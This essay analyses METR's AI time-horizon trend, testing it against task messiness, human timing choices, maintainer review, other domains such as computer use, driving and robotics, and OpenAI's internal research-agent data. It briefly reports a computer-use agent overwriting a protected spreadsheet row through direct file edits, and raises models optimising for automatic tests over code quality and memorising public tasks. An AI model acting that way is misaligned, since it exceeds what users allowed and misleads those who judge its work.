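Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. Subtracting 8 percentage points for each point of messiness would soon give a success rate below zero, so the logit scale is better for judging what this implies for real research. Near a success rate of 50%, 8 percentage points is about 0.32 on that scale. Raising messiness from 3.2 to between 9 and 15 would then cut a 50% success rate to between 13% and 2%. If the success curve has a slope β of 1, the 50% time horizon would be roughly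 7 to 46 times shorter, which is a lag of 10 to 20 months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

This gives only a rough idea of the effect's size, since it extends the relationship far beyond the tasks that METR rated. It may also overstate the effect, because METR chose factors that it expected to be relevant to AI performance and to make tasks harder. Kwa and colleagues call these factors somewhat adversarially selected against the models of the time, and they expect adjustments based on the score to work less well for models released much earlier or later.

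### Progress on the two halves

Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. Progress on longer tasks was also not obviously slower in the messier half, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau there.

In the level-and-slope formula, with release date in place of log compute, this means c is negative and d is close to zero. Messiness lowers the level but doesn't seem to change the slope. Equal gains in percentage points can still differ on the logit scale, where a rise from 10% to 50% is slightly larger than one from 40% to 80%.

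METR's forecast is much more sensitive to the slope of the trend than to its level. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of about 7 months, which implies that systems would reach month-long tasks 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true horizon is half as long, that date moves back by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would move it back by 4.8 years.

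### How large a difference could have gone unnoticed

The evidence for equal slopes is thin. Splitting 104 tasks by both length and messiness leaves an average of 26 in each group, and the group of short, messy tasks is probably smaller, because messier tasks tend to be longer. Models from before 2023 solved almost none of these tasks, so the comparison covers less than two and a half years of progress.

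If each short group has 26 tasks, and 40% of the tasks in a group change from failure to success between the oldest and newest models, the standard error of that gain is about 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such gains is about 14 points, so a 95% interval for the difference extends about 27 points either way.

Suppose both halves started at 30%, and the tidier half rose to 70% while the messier half improved half as fast on the logit scale. The messier half would have reached 50%, a gain 20 points smaller than the tidier half's. That difference is well inside the margin of error, and the real margin is wider because METR's tasks come in families of similar tasks. The data are consistent both with equal slopes and with progress on messy tasks being about half as fast.

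One of the paper's main authors seems to accept the general point. In a note METR published nine months later, the author writes that the data are insufficient for some analyses of subsets, because building and timing tasks is expensive and the team did only as much of it as the main result required.

The comparison also covers a limited range of messiness. Both halves lie below 9, the bottom of the range for a research paper, and some messiness factors hardly vary. A program scores every task, and no task involves another autonomous agent. The comparison therefore would not have detected any slower improvement at negotiating with people or at work that only a person can judge.

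Adding up the factors also hides the differences between them. In one small experiment, Kwa and colleagues made the task of finding a fact in a folder of documents messier by giving the files meaningless names and removing the relevant report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report name given in the question, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. In the messier version, it had no name to search for and looked more widely.

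There were only about a hundred runs in total, so the rise could be due to chance. Still, a change that more than doubled the time people needed did not make the task noticeably harder for o1, so people's sense of what is messy may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple, measurable properties that explain which tasks agents do well on. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, and attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data.

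### Should the messier half have been the headline?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong result. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making the chart of these results the main one, because Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness factors to capture how real tasks differ from theirs. Witkin also suspects that this chart would have attracted far less attention.

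This criticism is fair if the question is what AI could do in an ordinary software job in early 2025. A manager who read "one-hour tasks" on METR's main chart and gave an agent a messy one-hour task would probably have been disappointed.

The 30% figure reflects length as well as messiness, because messier tasks tend to be longer and length by itself lowers success. On the short tasks in the messier half, success rose by about 40 points, so by 2025 it was at least 40%. The long tasks must therefore account for much of the low overall figure. Giving that chart more prominence would still have mixed the effects of length and messiness.

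The best reply to Witkin is that METR's main claim is about growth. METR's later note lists the slope of the long-run trend and its extrapolation to month-long tasks as the most important numbers, ahead of any particular model's horizon. A low success rate on messy tasks in one year doesn't contradict a steady doubling time. To show that the trend misleads forecasters, Witkin would need evidence that growth is slower on the messier half, and the 30% figure doesn't show that. But this reply doesn't establish that the growth rate holds for messy work in general, because METR's test could have missed a large difference.

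Witkin also criticises how METR timed people. The engineers came mainly from the professional networks of METR's staff, and each task had only about three successful attempts. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin thinks gave them a reason to work slowly, though they also earned bonuses for finishing quickly. Like the other errors in human times discussed earlier, these problems probably distort the level of the trend more than its slope.

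Witkin's finding that many of the tasks are public casts more doubt on the slope. Of the 35 task families Witkin could check, 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. Models may have been trained on these tasks. If newer models have memorised more of them than older ones did, the trend will look too steep.

### Which people set the clock

Kwa and colleagues also made six tasks from real work, using five issues (requests to fix or improve a program) from one of METR's own code repositories and splitting one of them into two. The repository's maintainers, who know the code well, had already resolved the issues as part of their jobs. METR then gave four of the tasks to outside contractors like those who had timed its other tasks, and all six to three AI models.

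Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it (add it to the project) as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. The table gives the results for two of the models, averaged over several attempts.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
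|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 min | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0 |

The contractors, who often lacked knowledge of the tools and techniques in the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models had knowledge of the tools but handled the wider context of the project poorly. Task 11 required only simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models never fully completed it in about 30 attempts.

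A model's horizon depends on whose times define the length of a task. With a 39-minute horizon and a β of 1, o1 should have a success rate of about 83% on the four tasks that both groups did if the maintainers' times are used, and 31% if the contractors' times are used. Its average score was 0.43, much closer to the contractors' figure, although four tasks are too few to be conclusive and a score is not quite a success rate. Kwa and colleagues conclude that METR's horizons may correspond better to the work of people with little knowledge of a project.

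tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, thinks this conclusion should have gone further. Most software developers know their code well, so a forecast of when AI will automate their jobs should compare AI with them. METR instead chose tasks that need little context and gave them to people who had little, which makes for a fair contest but one unlike the job.

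That seems right for forecasts about experienced staff, but for a company deciding between an AI system and a freelancer, the contractor's time is the better measure. A horizon of 12 hours in contractor time would be 40 minutes to 2.4 hours in maintainer time. If the ratio stays constant, both horizons grow at the same rate, and the maintainers' horizon lags by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the recent pace.

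The ratio might shrink as tasks get longer. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on the five-minute tasks, but under 6 times as long on the one 20-minute task they tried. We would expect this if much of their time went into learning the code, since that time grows more slowly than the length of the task. If the ratio does shrink, a horizon measured in maintainer time would grow faster than METR's. But the evidence is a single task, and the contractor's solution to it wasn't good enough to merge.

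Leaving out failed human attempts shifts the measured task lengths in the other direction. METR measures a task's length only from people who succeeded, who may be the faster ones. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa and colleagues left them out partly because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or the prospect of better pay on another task.

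### Passing tests and getting code merged

Automatic scoring may also make AI systems look more useful than they are. A program can run tests on new code, but it can't easily check whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced a study of how success on SWE-bench Verified translates into real-world effectiveness. A summary of METR's work, *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

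A rejection rate of this size can reduce a time horizon by much more than half. Let p be the share of attempts that pass the tests and q the share of passing attempts that maintainers accept. The share they merge is then

merged = q · p

Suppose maintainers would merge 60% of the attempts that pass the tests (q = 0.6), whatever the task's length. For them to merge half of all attempts, 83% must pass. With a β of 1, a system reaches 83% on tasks one-fifth as long as those on which it reaches 50%, so a two-hour horizon becomes 24 minutes. If q is 0.5, every attempt would have to pass, so the system has no 50% horizon. In practice, maintainers probably accept a larger share of short fixes, so some horizon would remain.

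If q is the same for old and new models, the horizon for merged code grows at the same rate as METR's horizon. It grows faster if newer models also write cleaner code, and more slowly if training on automatic tests makes models better at passing tests than at writing good code. An average rejection rate can't distinguish between these cases. Maintainers also reject code by people, and in METR's small test they would have sent back one of the four contractors' solutions, so the rejection rate for models should be compared with the rate for human work.

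Maintainers in METR's test took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a submission. If only half of the submissions are good enough, they spend 7 minutes reviewing for each usable fix, which is longer than the 5 minutes they would need to write a simple one themselves. The comparison favours AI much more on longer tasks, as long as review time doesn't grow in proportion.

### Why progress might be slower where scoring is hard

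The slope could plausibly differ outside METR's tasks because developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, and a developer could also train on any task that METR can score automatically. METR points out in its note that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. Naam similarly criticises the need to score tasks automatically for favouring tidy tasks over messy ones.

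Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's comparison of tidy and messy tasks can't test this, because a program scored the tasks in both halves and the data end in May 2025, before much of the recent acceleration.

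Performance on messy work has also improved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that estimated success on the company's research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

### Tasks that require judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues went beyond tasks that can be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require the kind of judgment AI research needs. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

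By this account, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

Designing a good evaluation is much closer to a researcher's job than most of METR's earlier tasks, so this result is better evidence of a large gap in level than the messiness scores are. It provides little evidence about the slope. A design that needs one more day of work counts as not useful, just like a hopeless one, so the count of useful designs could stay at zero for years while the designs improved. Researchers could detect progress earlier by grading every design on a finer scale and giving the same task to older models.

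The graders would also have to agree with one another. When METR's maintainers independently graded the same code, their scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91. The contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, although they graded the same kind of work and took more than twice as long. Even experts may disagree about what makes a research design or a philosophical argument good, and the more they disagree, the more tasks METR will need to tell slow progress from none.

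## Nine domains, from mathematics to driving

All of METR's own tasks come from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applies the time-horizon method to nine other benchmarks, using scores that others had already published. The benchmarks cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), mathematics (MATH and AIME), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), operating a computer (OSWorld and WebArena), questions about videos (Video-MME), robot arms (RLBench) and driving under human supervision (Tesla's Full Self-Driving).

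### Estimating horizons from a single score

METR's usual method needs each system's result on each task, but most public benchmarks give only an overall percentage. METR therefore adapted its success curve:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Task length t, horizon h and slope β are as before. The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/4 for a question with four options and 1/1,000 for AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999.

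METR could estimate both the horizon, h, and the slope, β, when it had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. A single overall score can determine only one of them, so in those cases METR used the β from its software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If a system completes 35% of a set of ten-minute tasks whose answers can't be guessed, its odds of failure are 1.86 to 1. The tasks are therefore about one doubling beyond its horizon, which is about 5 minutes. If the true factor were 1.3, the horizon would be only about 2 minutes. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25%.

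Many of the human times are also rough estimates. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa attempted 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on practice for job interviews. AIME gives people three hours for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to such choices.

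### Levels and slopes in 2025

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not stated | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

METR's written findings give no figures for robot arms.

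A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of 21 to 27 months, which is consistent with METR describing computer use as about two years behind. If the computer-use horizon is lower than the software horizon but grows at the same rate, it should reach about 100 minutes in spring 2027, two years after software did.

Driving doesn't fit this pattern. METR gives Tesla's rate as 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, which is 3 to 10 times slower than the range for software and reasoning. METR suggested that horizons of seconds to minutes might grow to days or weeks within five years, but this depends on the doubling rate. Going from 2 minutes to a 40-hour week requires 10.2 doublings, which would take 3.4 years at one doubling every four months and 17 years at Tesla's rate.

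### Computer use in 2026

AI scores on the original OSWorld are now close to the ceiling. Its tasks take people about two minutes, and people complete 72% of them. In spring 2025, when the best AI score was 42.5%, Epoch AI expected a score above 85% by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version by June 2026, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists the best general model at 86.0% in August.

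*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, introduced 108 much longer jobs that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In one, an agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a guide, find receipts in an email account and charges on a bank's website, respond to a new email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best agent, again Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the jobs.

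The new jobs are 48 times as long, so the fall from 83.5% to 20.6% may not be a failure to transfer. If we treat every task as having the median length, METR's shortcut puts both scores roughly on one scale.

| Date | Test | Median human time | Tasks completed | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OSWorld | 2 minutes | 42.5% | 1.4 minutes |
| June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 2 minutes | 83.5% | 13 minutes |
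| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 96 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 96 minutes | 41.7% | 65 minutes |

The September score, from AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, is for Claude Fable 5.1. Steel.dev lists two scores in between, 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

The two estimates for June agree fairly well, and by September the implied horizon had doubled about 5.5 times, or roughly once every three months. That is close to the recent rate for software. In June, the software horizon was 12 hours or more, at least 36 to 55 times as long as the one for computer use, so the gap had hardly narrowed in proportion. Computer use is therefore on course to reach 100 minutes by spring 2027 or somewhat earlier, as expected from a level shift. The exact rate is uncertain because the scores come from different set-ups and the benchmark changed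 over the summer.

Job length explains less of the difficulty in computer use than in software, though. The shortcut implies a horizon of 17 minutes for Claude Opus 4.7, so it should complete nearly 40% of half-hour jobs, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20 to 24% of the jobs under 45 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. However, its evidence is about how success varies with job length at one date, so it provides little information about how fast horizons grow.

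### Driving

METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the person taking over from the system) as success at a one-hour task. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, on average m hours apart, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−t/m). This equals 50% when t ≈ 0.69 · m.

*The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, an analysis on a personal blog, uses later volunteer reports from the website that supplied METR's data. By its figures, Tesla's software went from 395 miles per critical disengagement in version 13 to about 1,950 in version 14 in June 2026. The fitted doubling time is 0.97 years (about 12 months), shorter than METR's 20 months but about three times as long as the recent doubling time for software tasks.

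At METR's assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, with equal distances on each, an average of 1,950 miles between critical disengagements gives a 50% horizon of about 34 hours. (METR may have counted milder disengagements too, which would make its own figures lower.) This is longer than any software horizon that METR can measure reliably, so driving is hardly behind software in horizon length. But a 50% chance of a critical disengagement is too high for someone to sleep in the car. The 99% horizon is only about half an hour, and a person who drove half an hour each way every day would have to intervene about once every seven weeks.

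The blog estimates that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, removed its safety drivers at the equivalent of about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement. That is 4.6 doublings beyond Tesla's figure. Tesla would reach that level around 2031 at the blog's rate, in 2034 at METR's rate, and around the end of 2027 at one doubling every four months. A forecaster who applied the software slope to driving could therefore be wrong by several years. Tesla missed its own promise to deliver unsupervised driving by the end of 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

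These dates are very uncertain. The blog fitted its trend to six data points, and by 2032 its 90% interval spans about a factor of 100. An early release of version 14 briefly appeared to manage 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but that figure came from a handful of drives. Disengagement rates also depend on where and how people drive. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reports that miles per disengagement for Nuro, another developer, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says that the state's disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, and proposes to replace them with other measures.

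METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't get comparable data. The slow rate of improvement may therefore reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving in general.

### Robots

Robotics has no comparable series of horizons. A co-author of METR's original study put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which assessed robots task by task in February 2026, found that warehouse robots picked varied objects with over 99% reliability. One company's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. No robot could assemble IKEA furniture.

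These robots mostly use specialised models. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models that directly controlled a pair of real robot arms. Each model made 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best average score was 48.4%, including credit for partial progress, and full completion was fairly rare. But the record score doubled every 53.9 days for models released between July and October 2026 (95% interval: 36 to 60 days).

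This trend can't continue for long, since one more doubling would bring the score to nearly 100%. It is also a trend in scores on fixed tasks, so we can't compare it directly with a doubling of task length. The action limit held the scores down, and Leet and colleagues think a higher limit would almost certainly raise completion rates. They also describe another group's tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups when it could also write control programs. A run took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

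*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, reports that specialised models that scored over 90% on a set of simulated tasks dropped to around 50% when researchers changed the scenes and instructions. Within weeks of Astra's release, a system built on a general model scored 94.0% on the altered tasks. A forecast of slow progress based on the specialised models would have been wrong.

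Many simulated tests pause the world while the model computes, which hides how slow general models are. The paper reports that on one benchmark, models computed for an average of 55 minutes to produce between 8 and 76 seconds of movement. Robots have improved quickly from a low level, which is consistent with either the same slope as software or a steeper one.

### Why the domains differ

Poor perception explains part of the gap in computer use. The original OSWorld paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures. But agents were about as far behind on WebArena, where they could read pages as text, so perception can't be the whole cause. By 2026 the common failures were different. On OSWorld 2.0, agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task and submitted work without checking it.

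Tools matter because a model can often replace an unfamiliar interface with code. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort working through programs, files and other direct access instead of the screen. This was efficient, but in one job it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to control robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. According to Leet and colleagues' summary, direct control is improving but is less reliable than having the model write or train a controller.

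*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes the success of software agents to four conditions: models can read and write the environment directly, programs can check the results, training data are abundant, and developers can easily copy and reset the environment. For physical robots, each condition is missing to some degree. An early OpenAI programming model learned from 54 million public code repositories, while 50 people needed a year to collect 350 hours of data for one large robotics data set. Physical mistakes can also be permanent, as when a robot in Leet and colleagues' tests squeezed a pen cap and shot it out of reach.

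Driving shows that abundant data does not guarantee fast progress. Tesla's fleet had driven 10 billion miles by 2026, yet its horizon grew much more slowly than software horizons. The system probably learned little about rare dangers because most of those miles were uneventful.

The need for high reliability, by contrast, mainly affects the level of the time horizon. With METR's usual curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortens the horizon about 200-fold. Epoch AI, which assumed a slightly steeper curve, estimated 100-fold, which would reduce a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. As long as the shape of the curve stays the same, this factor is constant and doesn't change the doubling time. Strict safety requirements can therefore explain why driverless cars arrive late, but not why Tesla's horizon doubles slowly.

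### Where task length is a poor scale

A time horizon is only meaningful if longer tasks are harder, and questions about longer videos are not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this would not mean that the model could do 16 hours of human work.

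METR checked whether irrelevant material in long videos could explain this, using 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of each video are needed for the answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant length, which was not clearly different from zero. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video.

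METR excludes similar cases from its own tasks. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. In what METR considers a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system.

Even within programming and science, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did about as well on questions that take experts a long time as on quick ones, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably. In computer use, people can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that acts on still screenshots clicks where it used to be. Only 11% of the OSWorld 2.0 jobs that take people under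 half an hour were easy for agents.

Counting an agent's steps doesn't solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a 20-step job into an 80-step one, so a high count may be a sign of error.

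A horizon from one domain can be very misleading. For example, Epoch AI cites a speculative calculation in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. That may be right for chess, but the programs couldn't do anything else.

### Release dates and training compute

METR's domains are also a selective sample, because researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

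All the trends are measured against release date, so they test whether a trend over time in one domain holds in others. If C is training compute and log C grows by g a year, compute adds (b + d·D) · g to the logit each year in the level-and-slope formula. A slow trend in a domain can mean that compute helps less there (d is negative) or that developers increased compute more slowly there (g is small).

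This ambiguity is modest for mathematics, programming and computer use, because mostly the same general models set the records, so g is similar. The similar growth rates in these domains suggest that compute helps about equally in each, unless developers gave one of them much more specialised training. Tesla's driving system is a separate model whose training compute is not in METR's data, so its slow doubling could come from either cause. To tell the two apart, researchers would need driving results for models that differ in training compute but share algorithms and data, like the Llama and Qwen families that Whitfill and colleagues used for software.

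## Research work inside OpenAI and Epoch AI

Forecasters pay particular attention to AI research because AI systems that do it well could speed up their own development. Benchmarks are a weak substitute for the real job. METR (2026) notes that most tests of AI research report no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours. It also thinks that agents may solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. In September and November 2026, OpenAI reported how often coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) succeeded at tasks that the company's own researchers gave them.

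### How OpenAI counts a success

METR times people on each task and scores the result with a program. OpenAI can't do this when its researchers give a coding agent whatever work they need done that day, so it uses another AI agent as a classifier. The classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out, judges whether the coding agent succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI uses this time estimate as the measure of difficulty.

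OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success rates. If the classifier can't determine the outcome of 20 tasks out of 100, and agents succeed on 46% of the other 80 (37 tasks), the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Vague requests are probably more common among the excluded tasks, so the published rates may describe the more clearly specified work. OpenAI also drops any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, and it counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

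Tasks in the September data could count as successes even if people helped. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeed on 40% of such tasks and people help with half of those successes, the unaided rate is 20%. In November, OpenAI described its figures as the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. It had also changed its method in other ways, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single series.

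### Progress at 50% and 80% reliability

The November report compares March with October 2026.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

Within this range of task lengths, agents did worse on the longer tasks in both months, but they improved on them at least as fast as on the shorter ones.

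These four percentages are enough to estimate time horizons roughly. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's success curve is a straight line on the logit scale, so two points determine it. In March the logits were −1.21 and −1.90, a drop of 0.69 for one doubling of task length. A 50% success rate has a logit of 0, and reaching it from −1.21 takes 1.74 halvings of length, from 2.8 hours to 51 minutes. In October the logits were −0.16 and −0.62, a drop of 0.46 per doubling, which puts the 50% horizon at 133 minutes.

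The logit of 80% is 1.39. The March line reaches that value after another two halvings, at 13 minutes. The October line is flatter and reaches it after three, at 16 minutes.

| Success probability | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A doubling time of 5 months falls between METR's original figure for software, 7 months, and its recent one, 3.6. A doubling time of 19 months is close to METR's figure for Tesla's driving system. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a forecast based on the software trend would have been roughly right about the research tasks that agents complete half the time, but badly wrong about those they complete reliably.

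The 80% result is much less secure, because it lies far outside the data. The shorter group is centred on 2.8 hours, about ten times the length of a 16-minute task. If the two lines continued towards shorter tasks, they would cross at about 8 minutes, where both give 87%. On anything shorter, October's agents would be worse than March's, which is hard to believe. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the percentages and assumptions:

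| Assumption | 50% horizon, March and October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March and October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages as published | 51 and 133 min | 5 months | 13 and 16 min | 19 months |
| October rate for longer tasks is 33% instead of 35% | 51 and 139 min | 5 months | 13 and 24 min | 8 months |
| October rate for longer tasks is 37% | 51 and 126 min | 5 months | 13 and 10 min | Horizon shrinks |
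| One task in ten is impossible | 60 and 181 min | 4 months | 15 and 26 min | 9 months |
| The line has the same slope in both months | 37 and 150 min | 3.5 months | 7 and 28 min | 3.5 months |

Changing a single figure by two percentage points can turn slow growth into fairly fast growth, or into decline, while the 50% horizon hardly changes. The horizons in the fourth row cover only tasks that someone could have done. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, and failures on those requests matter little at 50% but make 80% much harder to reach.

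The last row uses the same slope for every line, which METR found fits its own data best. These lines miss OpenAI's four percentages by at most 1.5 points, yet they give a doubling time of 3.5 months at every success probability. The slow growth at 80% therefore depends on differences this small, which the classifier could easily have got wrong.

Results on shorter tasks are the proper check. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used OpenAI's results by task length to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be lower. The 16-minute estimate supports the low level in the first row and counts against the 28 minutes in the last. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark forecasts implied. Growth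 at 80% was therefore probably slower than at 50%, though the 19-month figure is very rough.

### How far behind the benchmark

OpenAI's agents reached similar 50% horizons on real research tasks about 14 months after models reached them on METR's tasks. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that METR gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI's agents nearly matched this in October 2026. Their 50% horizon in March was 51 minutes, a little above the 40 minutes that o1 reached on METR's tasks in December 2024, so the lag was similar then.

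At a 50% success rate, the lag behind results on METR's tests looks constant, but at 80% it seems to have grown. In March, the agents' 80% time horizon was 13 minutes, roughly 13 months behind. By October it was 16 minutes, still short of the 20 minutes that o3 had reached on METR's tests in spring 2025, so the lag was at least 18 months.

The comparison assumes that hours are comparable across the two settings. METR's hours come from people who were new to the code, and OpenAI's are a classifier's estimates. If one measure consistently gave more hours than the other for the same work, the true lag would be longer or shorter than 14 months.

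### Which work agents do well

Task length explains only part of the difference in success rates. The rates by type of work, some of them from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, cover a wide range:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
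| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

The gap between 79% and 25% is 2.4 on the logit scale. Closing it would take 13 to 16 months at the rates of improvement in the two length groups. Some of the gap probably reflects task length, since checking a training run may take minutes and changing a serving system may take days. Success rates vary less across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure-building tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

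With differences this large, the average success rate depends heavily on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 75% of questions and 30% of coding tasks. If questions rise from half of the work to 70%, the average rises from 52.5% to 61.5%, even though no agent has improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such shifts might explain part of the rise since March. OpenAI's September data give this some support, since agent use grew notably between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two types of work with the highest success rates.

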